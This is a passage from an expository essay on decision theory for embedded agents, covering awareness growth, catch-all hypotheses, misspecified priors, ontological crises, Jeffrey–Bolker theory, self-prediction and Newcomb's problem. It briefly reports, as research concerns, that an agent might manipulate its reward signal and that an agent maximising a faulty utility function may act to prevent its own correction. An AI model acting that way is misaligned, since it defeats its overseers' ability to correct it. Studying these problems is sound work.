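Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximises expected utility before and after the discovery, and that her ranking of lotteries over the old outcomes stays the same. Their main axiom concerns acts that have the same outcome in every new state. The agent must rank such acts as she did before. It follows that, for any two old states s and t,

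P⁺(s) / P⁺(t) = P(s) / P(t),

where P⁺ is her probability after the discovery. To see why, note that the seller used to be indifferent between gaining 2 units of utility if prices rise and gaining 3 if they fall, because 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3. Neither gain pays anything if no buyer turns up, so by the axiom she is still indifferent. Then 2P⁺(rise) = 3P⁺(fall), and the ratio is still 3 to 2. Bayes' rule removes states and scales up the rest in proportion. This rule adds states and scales down the rest in proportion, hence the name.

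If the seller gives "no buyer" a probability of 0.10, the rule yields 0.54 for a rise and 0.36 for a fall. Waiting is then worth 0.54 × 330 + 0.36 × 270 + 0.10 × 240 = 299.4, so she should accept the 300. But the rule doesn't supply the 0.10, and her decision depends on it. If the probability of no buyer is q, waiting is worth 306(1 − q) + 240q, which exceeds 300 only if q is below 1/11. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their model doesn't predict the probability of new events, and reply that Bayesian theory doesn't predict the prior either. That is fair, but the seller has to make this new judgement just when she needs to decide.

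The same rule covers possibilities an agent had conceived of but given probability zero. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but did not think one could lead to the other. Discovering a new outcome can also eliminate old states, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have generalised the theorem to allow for this.

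### Does the new possibility split an old one?

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) argue that rationality does not always require keeping the old ratios. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for you, which had not occurred to you.

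Suppose your probabilities were 0.8 for an affair and 0.2 for friendship, and you now give the party 0.5. If you halve the older probabilities, and only friends would plan a party, an affair now has a probability of 0.4 and friendship 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The ratio of affair to friendship has gone from 4:1 to 2:3, which seems reasonable. But if there is no party, an affair is still four times as likely as friendship. Steele and Stefánsson call the general principle Awareness Rigidity. It requires that P⁺(A | T*) = P(A), where T* is the proposition that one of the old possibilities is true.

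Steele and Stefánsson think even this principle can fail. Suppose a filmgoer doesn't know whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy. Then she realises that its language may be easy or hard. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose easy language, which she associates with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely to her. The new distinction only divides her old possibilities, so T* is certain and the principle forbids this change. A defender could reply that she is correcting an earlier lapse, because she already knew about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she could not have made the inference without distinguishing easy from hard language. The defender's reply seems to have some force for an ideal reasoner, but it is little help to someone who has just thought of a new distinction.

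Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, goes further with a pair of cases. In one, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. Someone is singing in the shower, and you think it is equally likely to be the landlord or the tenant, Bob. Then you realise that there might be another tenant. In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Reasonable probabilities might be these:

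| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.1 |

In the shower case, the landlord and Bob stay equally likely, while "a tenant is singing" rises from 0.5 to 0.6. In the coin case, heads and tails stay equally likely, while the lion becomes less likely than heads. The two cases began with the same probabilities and the same logical relations, so no rule that takes only these as input can give both answers. Steele and Stefánsson had suggested preserving the ratio between two propositions' probabilities only when the new possibility, treated as evidence, wouldn't affect how they compare. Mahtani shows that their definition treats the coin like the singer. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so they must stay equally likely, which implies that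 a fair coin becomes more likely to land tails than heads once Stonehenge is a possible picture.

The seller faces the same choice. If she treats having no buyer as a third possibility alongside a rise and a fall, her probabilities are 0.54 for a rise, 0.36 for a fall and 0.10 for no buyer, and she should accept. If she instead treats it as one of the things that can happen in a falling market, she should leave the rise at 0.6 and divide the remaining 0.4 into 0.3 for a fall with a buyer and 0.1 for no buyer. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 330 + 0.3 × 270 + 0.1 × 240 = 303, so she should wait, even though the probability of no buyer is still 0.10.

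Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani by separating two stages. The agent first works out how the new possibility fits among the old ones, then extends her probabilities to it. Mahtani looks for the missing information in attitudes the agent already had. For example, a guest visiting Bob for the first time would be mildly surprised to meet another tenant, whereas an old friend would be astonished, even if neither had ever thought about it. If such dispositions count as probabilities, and new evidence prompted the thought, Bayes' rule can explain the change. Mahtani does not fully explain cases in which a possibility occurs to someone without new evidence.

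Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, shows that an agent who follows reverse Bayesianism may seem to violate it if she has even slight doubts about her probabilities. Suppose she is 60% confident in a prior that makes a rise and a fall equally likely, and 40% confident in one that makes a rise twice as likely as a fall, and she acts on whichever she trusts more. She then becomes aware of a new distinction. The first prior can be extended in three ways, and she gives each 20% confidence. The second can be extended in only one way, which keeps the full 40%. She now acts on the extension of the second prior, so her ratio of rise to fall changes from 1:1 to 2:1. If the favoured prior can be extended in enough ways, this can happen however small her initial doubt. The result depends on her acting on a single prior. If she averaged over both, her probabilities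 for a rise and a fall would stay the same. Schipper still expects reverse Bayesianism to be useful in economics, where many results about contracts depend on ratios of probabilities.

### None of the above

A cautious seller might include a column headed "something else" from the start, which philosophers call a catch-all. When she thinks of a new possibility, she takes its probability out of that column, and Bayes' rule does not have to change. De Canson defends this approach in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. On this view, becoming aware of something always means drawing finer distinctions within what one already allowed for.

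Steele and Stefánsson object that the agent could define "everything else" only by reference to a complete set of possibilities, which she doesn't have. They admit that this objection may rule out too much, since people often have opinions about propositions they can't spell out. A catch-all possibility clearly makes sense for someone drawing balls from an urn without knowing what colours are in it. If a quarter of her draws so far have been of colours she had not seen before, she has some basis for estimating the probability that the next one will be new too.

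The "something else" column needs a utility as well as a probability. Suppose the seller gives "something else" a probability of 0.05 if she waits, and scales down the rest. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 306 + 0.05x = 290.7 + 0.05x, where x is the value of whatever she has failed to imagine. She should wait if x is above 186, but it is hard to see how she could judge whether it is. Karni and Vierø (2016) prove a representation theorem for agents who expect to make discoveries, and it assigns a utility to outcomes the agent cannot describe. But the theorem derives this utility from preferences the agent already has, so it cannot help her form those preferences.

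A catch-all also makes it hard to update on evidence. To update on a cut in interest rates, she would need to know how likely the cut was if "something else" were true, and an unspecified theory doesn't imply that probability.

### When every hypothesis is false

An agent may list every hypothesis it can formulate and still miss the true one. Each hypothesis h assigns a probability h(x) to every finite sequence x of observations, and the agent gives h an initial weight w(h), with the weights summing to 1. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses with positive weight. Embedded agents like Emmy usually cannot satisfy it, because they are smaller than their world.

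One guarantee survives without it. The agent's own probability for x is M(x) = Σ w(h) · h(x), summed over all hypotheses. None of the terms is negative, so M(x) is at least as large as any one of them:

M(x) ≥ w(h) · h(x), and therefore −log M(x) ≤ −log h(x) − log w(h).

After each observation, the agent incurs a log loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it had just given to that observation. These probabilities multiply to M(x), so the losses add up to −log M(x). The agent's total loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most −log w(h). With 1024 equally weighted hypotheses, this bound is 10 bits, however many observations the agent makes. The bound holds wherever the observations come from.

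The guarantee is only relative, and it can hold while the agent's beliefs go badly wrong. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 2/3 of the time and that it lands heads 1/3 of the time, and gives each a weight of 1/2. Every head doubles the odds on the first hypothesis and every tail halves them, so the odds are 2^(heads − tails). After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by about 80 on average, which makes the agent practically certain of a false hypothesis. Because the difference keeps crossing zero, the agent will later be just as certain of the other hypothesis, and its beliefs never converge.

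The agent is also not calibrated. If it were, events it gives a probability of 2/3 would happen about 2/3 of the time, but when it gives heads that probability, heads comes up half the time. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, the agent would settle on 2/3 and stay wrong. If it had initially given even a tiny probability to the true frequency, its predictions would have converged to that frequency with probability 1.

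Predictions that are good relative to the alternatives don't guarantee good actions. When this agent favours heads, it will pay 0.66 for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads, losing 0.16 on average. The guarantee also covers only what the agent actually observes. If a landlady sells every flat to the first bidder, a hypothesis can predict all her sales perfectly and be completely wrong about what would happen if she waited. Realizability alone doesn't solve this problem, because she may never gather the evidence that would favour the true hypothesis. Theorems secure realizability for some idealised agents in worlds containing others like them, but those agents need more computing power than any physical agent has.

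### Carrying a utility function into a new model

When an agent adopts a better model of the world, its goals may still be defined in terms of the old one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in an agent's model. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, which has no atoms in that classical sense, its utility function is undefined on the new model's states.

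An agent could avoid the crisis by valuing only its own inputs, as AIXI does with its reward signal, because these stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about changes in the world, a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may find ways to manipulate the signal.

De Blanc proposes translating the utility function instead. Both models have finitely many hidden states and share the same actions and sensory inputs. A map φ takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is the average utility of those old states, weighted by their probabilities. To choose φ, de Blanc adds a map from old states to new ones and looks for the pair of maps that makes the two models match most closely. For each action, he translates a new state into the old model, uses that model to predict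 the result, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. He does the same in the other direction and for sensory inputs. He measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and chooses the maps that minimise the total.

In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five squares. His program maps the new right end to the old right end with near certainty, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. The program maps the new middle square to the old second and third squares with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496.

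The result is less reassuring if the agent wanted to stand on the second square. The translation then gives the new middle square a utility of about one half. That may be about right if the agent wanted to be left of centre, but if it wanted to be next to the left end, the middle square should be worth nothing to it. The two models describe only how the squares are connected, so they don't show why the agent cared about the second one.

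De Blanc requires the map φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on labels. This could reverse an agent's preferences. Suppose a corridor leads at random to one of two rooms that look alike and have no exit, and the agent values only the first. A map that swaps the rooms scores as well as one that doesn't, so the method could choose either. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it takes too much computation for large models. In his corridor test, the search found several locally best solutions, and he reported the best of ten runs.

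*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) instead has the designer write specifications, and the agent looks for objects in its learned model that match them. "The square with nothing to its right" picks out the correct end of either corridor, which avoids the trouble with structure. But a specification of atoms may match nothing, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that errors in the model will become errors in the utility function. The agent should therefore recompute its utilities as the model improves. This creates a conflict, because an agent that maximises its current, faulty utility function may calculate that it should prevent the corrections.

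### Worlds or events?

Perhaps utility should not be defined on complete states of a model. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues against what he calls reductive utility, the view that a utility function is a computable function from complete physical worlds to numbers. On this view, an agent would have to know what worlds are made of before it could want anything. Demski's alternative, taken from the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms, is for the agent to assign probabilities and values directly to events, which can involve anything it can think about, from chairs to quarks. As in Jeffrey's formula, an event's value is an average over more specific cases, but there need not be any most specific cases. An agent that learns about quarks can add propositions about them and still value chairs.

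Demski's other argument concerns an agent that gets utility 1 if someone ever presses a button and 0 otherwise. No program can compute this function from a complete history of the world, because after any number of days without a press, someone might still press the button tomorrow. The agent's expectations can still be computable. Suppose it assigns probability 1/2 to the button never being pressed, 1/4 to a first press on day 1, 1/8 to a first press on day 2, and so on. After n days without a press, the probability that one will still come is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), which is 1/9 after three days. This is also the agent's expected utility, which it can calculate without inspecting an infinite history.

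In a review of the essay, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed that the problem of ontology is real but thought that Demski had offered only a hint of a solution. He would still have to specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how their values change with experience. The averaging rule does little to specify either. For example, the seller might have valued "a flat in the catchment area" at 10 and now distinguish two equally likely cases, a flat near the school and one that merely has the right postcode. Values of 10 and 10 for the two cases satisfy the rule, and so do 20 and 0.

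Kosoy also gave a case in which the expectations themselves are uncomputable. In it, the button is pressed on day n if a randomly chosen computer program halts after n steps. Any number of days is easy to simulate, but the probability that the button is ever pressed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. She doubts that utility functions like the one for the button are worth accommodating, because some of them leave the agent with no best policy. For example, if the agent also gains a little from each day's delay, it can always do better by pressing a day later, but never pressing is worst. Demski's answer is to aim for a limited loss instead of the best possible result.

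Another commenter, zulupineapple, pointed out that nobody evaluates utility on quarks. The agent chooses what its worlds are, and two are enough for the button, "pressed" and "not pressed". Demski replied that an agent sees only whether someone has pressed the button so far, and that it can always add detail to any world it imagines. He conceded, though, that his essay "actually only argues that there exists a plausibly-more-useful alternative" to one particular view. That seems right. Taking expectations turns any ordinary combination of probabilities and utilities into values for events, so the event-based framework is at least as general, but this doesn't show that utility functions are a mistake.

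Kosoy would keep utility functions and define them on the concepts the agent starts with. In her view, someone who cares about people has a rough model of what a person is, and physics adds detail about how people behave without replacing that model. She cites her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, as proof that a utility function can survive a change of physics, though the theory restricts preferences in a way she regards as its main drawback. Demski doubts that human values rest on any fixed set of concepts. A person might try to combine an economist's view of welfare with the belief that people have good or bad energy. What is valuable in one view can't be expressed in the other, and he thinks the philosophical work of combining them may never be finished. Kosoy sees no reason to expect principles of rationality to settle how such views should be combined. She would treat these cases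 as changes in a person's preferences, to be learned by observing the person. If she is right, the seller who wanted a flat in the catchment area will have some new preference once catchment areas are gone, but decision theory won't determine what it should be.

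## What counts as an option, and can an agent hold beliefs about its own choice?

Even if the seller knows what she wants and what might happen, she still has to list what she can do. She may not be able to "sell to this buyer for 300", because he may already have changed his mind. Suppose she gives that a probability of 0.1, and would then have to settle for 270. If the row in her table is "sell to him for 300", it is worth 300, because it assumes the sale goes through. If the row is "email him to accept", it is worth 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 270 = 297. If waiting is worth 299, she should accept according to the first wording and wait according to the second. The second is the better guide, because it includes the real risk that he has withdrawn. But the email may also fail to send, so she may not be able to "email him to accept" either.

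### Options an agent may be unable to take

*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) sets out three conditions that a good list of options would have to meet. It counts an act as something an agent can do if, with suitable beliefs and desires, she could reach a decision that would bring it about. First, every option should correspond to something she can do, because advising a hiker at a fork to fly is useless. Second, every act she can perform should have its own option. Third, the description of an option should contain nothing she is unsure of.

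These demands conflict. Suppose someone finds a blueberry but thinks it may be a poisonous tutsan berry. She can eat a blueberry, but "eat a blueberry" should not be on her list of options, because it leaves out the risk of poison. "Eat something" doesn't have that problem, but it doesn't distinguish eating the berry from eating the cracker in her bag.

Two examples of people who misjudge their abilities provide a test. In the first, from the philosopher Brian Hedden and quoted elsewhere by Schwarz, Jane reaches a fast, thigh-deep creek. She is able to ford it, and that would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. In the second, from *Options for Decision Theory* (Mullen 2018), someone straps down Benny's right arm without his noticing, then tells him to raise it.

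If options are the bodily acts an agent can in fact perform, fording is one of Jane's options and has the highest expected utility, so she should wade in. This is bad advice for someone who thinks the water may sweep her away. Benny can't raise his arm, so raising it isn't one of his options, and the theory can't explain why it is sensible for him to try. If options are instead the acts an agent believes she can perform, Benny ought to raise his arm because he believes he can, even though it is impossible.

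Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that theories of rationality should evaluate decisions instead of bodily acts. On this view, Jane compares deciding to ford the creek with deciding to look for an easier crossing upstream. Suppose fording successfully is worth 10 to her, being swept away −20, and the detour 6. If she gives herself a 0.7 chance of getting across, deciding to ford is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so she should decide on the detour. Benny can decide to raise his arm, and his decision is reasonable even though the arm does not move.

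Both verdicts seem right, but we also need a way to describe decisions. Schwarz uses Jeffrey's example of an expert marksman, who adjusts his aim to the wind and so chooses among thousands of slightly different ways of holding the rifle. "Decide to shoot at the target" does not distinguish these choices. A list of the forces in each of his joints would, but he doesn't know which list matches which choice. If someone offered him a prize for deciding on one exact combination of these forces, he would not be irrational for failing to win it.

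An agent can also be wrong about what she is able to decide. Suppose a demon monitors a hiker's brain and will strike her down as soon as she is about to decide to turn left. She cannot make that decision, though her state of mind may be the same as that of a hiker with no demon. Hedden wants an agent's options to depend only on her state of mind, and also to be things she can do. No state of mind rules out a demon, so no decision meets both requirements. Keeping both would mean that nobody has any options, so at least one must be dropped. Mullen says that an agent's options are the decisions she is certain she can make, and that she ought to do as much as she can of the best one. For agents who doubt their ability to decide, he treats options as counterfactual statements, which are not actions.

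Schwarz takes his own solution from robotics. Suppose a robot has a motor command that normally moves it left, but on a slippery floor it may not move. "Move left" is a bad description of the option because it leaves out the risk of slipping. "Move left with probability 0.8" resembles a proposal of Jeffrey's, but the robot must be able to revise the 0.8 when it learns about the floor. Schwarz therefore adds a label, L*, that stands for sending the command. The robot can give moving left a probability of 0.8 conditional on L*, and lower it to 0.5 if the floor seems slippery. He suggests that human choice works similarly, with one label for each internal state that can start an action. The labels don't describe those states, so an agent can become certain of L* by choosing it without becoming certain of any ordinary fact about the world.

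Jane gets the same advice whether her options are labels or decisions, and her probability of crossing given the label for fording is 0.7. When Benny's arm fails to move, he can learn from his mistake by lowering his probability that it will rise given the label he chose. The marksman can have thousands of labels without being able to describe what any of them does to his joints.

The demon is still a problem. If it would prevent the decision to turn left, nobody ever both makes that decision and is struck down, so the probability of being struck down given that decision is zero. The danger then has no effect on the expected utility of deciding to turn left, although it is plainly a reason not to try. Schwarz sets such cases aside by restricting decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions, but he worries that this may also exclude agents who merely suspect interference.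 The restriction is serious for an embedded agent, because other parts of the world can interfere with its workings. Schwarz's labels also resemble the buttons on Alexei's controller, because someone has to supply the list before the agent can deliberate.

### Savage's impossible acts

Savage's acts are functions from states to outcomes, so they don't need descriptions of this kind, but his theory needs a great many acts. His omelet example has two states and six different outcomes, which gives 6² = 36 functions. The cook can carry out only three of them, by breaking the sixth egg into the bowl, breaking it into a saucer, or throwing it away. Savage's axioms require her to rank all 36, including one that produces a six-egg omelet if the sixth egg is rotten and destroys five good eggs if it is fresh.

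Decision theorists call this requirement the rectangular field assumption. Savage relies on it because he derives the probabilities of events from preferences between acts that attach the same prizes to different states. The cook could perhaps rank the miraculous omelet by imagining that kitchens work differently. But an embedded agent is trying to reason about the actual world, and the theory requires it to rank acts that contradict its beliefs about cause and effect.

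In Savage's theory, states describe only what the agent does not control, so "I wait" is not an event and has no probability. The theory therefore cannot represent the seller's uncertainty about whether she will hold out, or about whether a buyer has guessed that she will.

### One algebra for acts, states and outcomes

Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed an alternative in the 1960s. Jeffrey–Bolker theory starts with a Boolean algebra of propositions, which is a collection that contains "not A", "A and B" and "A or B" whenever it contains A and B. "Prices rise", "I wait" and "I get 330" all belong to it. The agent ranks every proposition except the contradiction. Each proposition A has a probability P(A) and a quantity v(A), which may be negative and which adds up over propositions that exclude one another. Mathematicians call such a quantity a signed measure. The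 desirability of A is

U(A) = v(A) / P(A).

Suppose the seller assigns a probability of 0.3 and a desirability of 10 to selling to a family, and a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of 4 to selling to a developer. Then v is 0.3 × 10 = 3 for the family and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for the developer. "I sell to the family or the developer" has v = 3.4 and P = 0.4, so its desirability is 3.4 / 0.4 = 8.5. This is closer to 10 than to 4 because the family is the more likely buyer.

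Besides requiring a complete and transitive ranking, the theory has three main axioms:

- Averaging: if A and B cannot both be true and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks below A and above B. If she is indifferent between A and B, it ranks equal to both. In the example, 8.5 lies between 4 and 10.
- Impartiality: suppose A and B exclude each other and rank equally, and C excludes both and ranks differently from them. If "A or C" ranks equal to "B or C", the same must hold for every other such C. A and B then dilute C to the same extent, which means that they are equally probable.
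- Continuity: if a sequence of ever weaker or ever stronger propositions has A as its limit, anything strictly better or worse than A is also better or worse than every proposition far enough along the sequence.

Bolker proved that these axioms guarantee a suitable P and v if the algebra is complete and atomless. An algebra is complete if it contains the disjunction of any collection of its members, even an infinite one. It is atomless if every proposition other than the contradiction can be divided into more specific ones.

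Preferences determine less in this theory than in Savage's. Suppose an agent gives a rise and a fall in prices a probability of 1/2 each, with desirabilities 1 and −1, and that no proposition has a desirability as low as −2. Now keep v but replace her probabilities with

P′(A) = P(A) + v(A)/2.

The probability of a rise becomes 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Every desirability U becomes U/(1 + U/2), which is higher whenever U is higher, so the ranking of propositions stays the same. Her preferences therefore cannot show whether she thinks a rise has a probability of 1/2 or 3/4. The probabilities are unique only if desirability has no upper or lower bound. Joyce's 1999 book on causal decision theory deals with the problem by adding the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely, so preference is no longer the only source of the probabilities.

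The 2025 Alignment Forum essay that distinguished frameworks from rules for choosing argued for Jeffrey–Bolker theory on the grounds that a framework should be rich and austere. A rich framework can represent every proposition the agent can entertain, including propositions about herself. An austere one leaves out events she thinks are impossible. Savage's theory is neither, because it gives her acts no probabilities and makes her rank the miraculous omelet. Jeffrey–Bolker theory includes the proposition "I wait" and lets her leave out the omelet. This seems an advantage, but the theory uses an atomless algebra, which contains infinitely many propositions, and no physical agent can rank them all.

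The essay recommends the theory only as a starting point, and one of its authors thinks it needs something more to represent how an agent comes to see herself as having control over something. For example, "prices rise" may be the most desirable proposition in the seller's algebra, but nothing in the algebra shows that she cannot choose it. Mullen observes that Savage and Jeffrey both leave mostly open which objects of preference are options. Schwarz's labels could be added to the algebra to mark the options, but the theory would then inherit his difficulty with interference.

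### Does deciding exclude predicting?

Jeffrey–Bolker theory gives "I wait" a probability even while the seller is making up her mind. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that a theory of decision should not do this. Wolfgang Spohn took a similar position in 1977. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two theses. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent gives none of her options a probability of zero or one. The strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all. Most of the dispute concerns the strong thesis, which Levi thinks makes Jeffrey's theory unacceptable. Rabinowicz replies that a weaker version of the theory would survive, because the evidential rule for valuing an act uses only the probabilities of outcomes given the act, and an agent might have these without having a probability for the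 act itself.

One of Spohn's arguments relies on betting. Normally, if someone thinks an event has a probability of 0.6, she will pay up to 6 for a bet that pays 10 if it happens. Suppose the seller values waiting at 4 less than accepting, and someone offers her bets that she will wait. If a bet costs 10 and pays 15, she should buy it and wait, because her gain of 5 outweighs the loss of 4. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to prize, but the gain of 2 is too small to make waiting worthwhile. Her willingness to bet depends on the gain and not on the ratio, so no ratio measures her probability of waiting.

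Rabinowicz accepts that an agent has no betting rate for her present options, but denies that she therefore has no probabilities for them. The offer of a bet changes what she is likely to do, so betting is a bad way to measure those probabilities. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, makes the same point with a bet on sleep. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for it. The drop in confidence doesn't show that he had no probability for falling asleep before anyone offered the bet.

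Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could reveal the probability in principle. The seller commits to buying or selling a bet on her waiting, whichever the other party demands, and she has no idea which. If she judges the commitment by its worst expected result, she will agree to it only if the ratio of price to prize equals her probability, because at any other ratio one side of the bet has an expected loss. Since she doesn't know which side she will be on, the commitment gives her no extra reason to wait or to accept. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare, so the arrangement would hardly ever work in practice.

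Levi argues that an agent deciding between acts does not have probabilities for which one she will do. Suppose she prefers act a to act b, and someone offers her a bet that she will do a. She can take the bet and do a, so she should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize. If she has a probability for doing a, and it equals her betting rate, then she is certain that she will do a. But Levi holds that an act is not an option for someone who is certain she won't do it, so b is not an option. Principles of rational choice would then never have an inferior option to rule out, and Levi thinks such principles would be empty.

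Rabinowicz objects that being willing to take the bet together with the act a is different from being willing to take the bet alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if she might not swerve. Levi answers that the agent controls both the bet and the act, so there is no doubt about whether she will combine them.

Hájek's objections seem stronger, because they do not depend on how bets work. An agent can reasonably doubt that she will choose rationally. Even if she is certain that she will, she may not yet know which choice is rational, and she deliberates to find out. Someone who is certain that she won't drink petrol with her dinner is still able to drink it. Levi's argument might work for an agent who sees immediately which option is best, but such an agent doesn't need to deliberate.

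Spohn also argues that the probability of an act has no role in choosing it, since the agent chooses the act she likes best, however likely it is. Levi took a similar position in 2007, allowing that an agent could coherently have such probabilities but calling them "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

Rabinowicz replies that an agent's probabilities for her own options can help her decide how to spend her time, because she need not think long about an unattractive option that she is unlikely to take. Hájek points to Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, which gives these probabilities a much larger role. The agent starts with probabilities for her options, calculates the options' expected utilities, shifts probability towards those that look better than her present state of indecision, and repeats. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that a deliberating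 agent is free to believe what she wants about her own actions, because these beliefs are so closely tied to the causes of her actions that she can create the evidence for them.

Joyce nevertheless agrees with Levi that it is always a mistake to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". Spohn is right that an act's probability is not in itself a reason for or against doing it, but it doesn't follow that the agent has no such probability.

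If an agent cannot assign probabilities to its own choices, it also cannot assign them to many other events. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when he believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any probability he gives to her being worried is also a probability of his going to Iraq, so under the strong thesis he cannot have either. Levi and Spohn accept this kind of consequence.

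Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. If a detective was 75% confident that the butler did it and is still working out what a new clue means, it is misleading to report her confidence as 75%, and she has not yet reached another figure. They think the dispute is partly about words, since someone could still call the old 75% her degree of belief. They defend a narrower thesis, that someone who is deliberating cannot also treat his choice as something to forecast from evidence about himself. In their example, a landlady asks a guest at breakfast whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order it today. While he is deciding, he can answer the second question only by making up his mind, though he may have a degree of belief that reflects a tentative decision.

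*Prediction and Decision* (2026) supports the distinction with a case in which neuroscientists control someone's behaviour through a chip in her brain. They tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, so she predicts the walk without having decided to take it. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, also thinks that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis. But *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) concludes that several arguments against using self-prediction in deliberation do not justify a complete ban. What a fully rational and strong-willed agent would do still matters to someone who expects to fall short of it.

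A ban on forecasting one's own choice is especially hard to maintain for an agent that others can predict. Suppose the seller thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the buyer has predicted she will wait, and that either prediction would have a 0.9 chance of being right. Then the probability that she will wait is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. She bases this figure on evidence about the buyer, not on a tentative decision, so it is the kind of forecast that Liu and Price exclude. Levi concludes that situations like this are not proper decision problems. But the seller still has to answer the buyer's offer, and if she can deliberate while believing that she will probably wait, she needs to know which lottery each answer would give her.

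## Which lottery belongs to an act that others can predict?

Suppose the buyer has already sealed his offer in an envelope. He wrote 320 if he predicted that the seller would accept whatever was inside, and 290 if he predicted that she would wait. If she waits, she can negotiate the offer up by 5. As before, she thinks there is a 0.7 probability that he predicted she would wait, and either prediction has a 0.9 chance of being right.

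She could use the probability of each offer given her answer. Her probability of accepting is 0.34, and 0.27 of that comes from cases in which he predicted it. So if she accepts, the envelope contains 320 with probability 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79, and accepting is worth about 314. Waiting is worth about 296 by the same method. But she could also reason that her answer can't change what is already on the paper, so the probability of 320 is 0.3 whatever she does. Accepting is then worth 299 and waiting 304. Her beliefs and utilities are the same in both calculations, but the lotteries attached to her answers differ, so accepting comes out better in the first and waiting in the second.

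### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a purer case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted she would one-box, and left it empty if he predicted she would two-box. He is right 99% of the time, whichever she chooses.

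| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Two boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

If she uses probabilities conditional on her choice, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

But the predictor has gone, and nothing she does now can fill or empty the box. Let p be her probability that it is full. If she holds p fixed, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so two-boxing is better by 1,000 whatever p is.

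The conflict does not require a remarkable predictor. With accuracy x, the conditional values are equal when

1,000,000x = 1,001,000(1 − x) + 1,000x,

which gives x = 0.5005. A predictor who is right 50.1% of the time is good enough to make one-boxing come out ahead.

Dominance reasoning gave the driver in the protection racket the wrong answer because her choice influenced the states. In Newcomb's problem the act does not influence the states, so the remedy for her case does not refute the dominance argument for two-boxing.

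Nozick reported that almost everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is, each side "thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". Philosophers still disagreed half a century later. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 31% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards one box, 39% favoured two boxes, and 31% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of the 48 decision theorists in the sample favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one.

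### Three supposition rules

Both calculations use the same utilities but weight them by different probabilities. P_a(o) denotes the probability of outcome o, supposing that the agent does a.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat the three main theories as different ways of filling in P_a:

- Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses P(o | a), the ordinary conditional probability.
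- Causal decision theory (CDT) uses P(o | do(a)), the probability of o if something from outside set the act to a.
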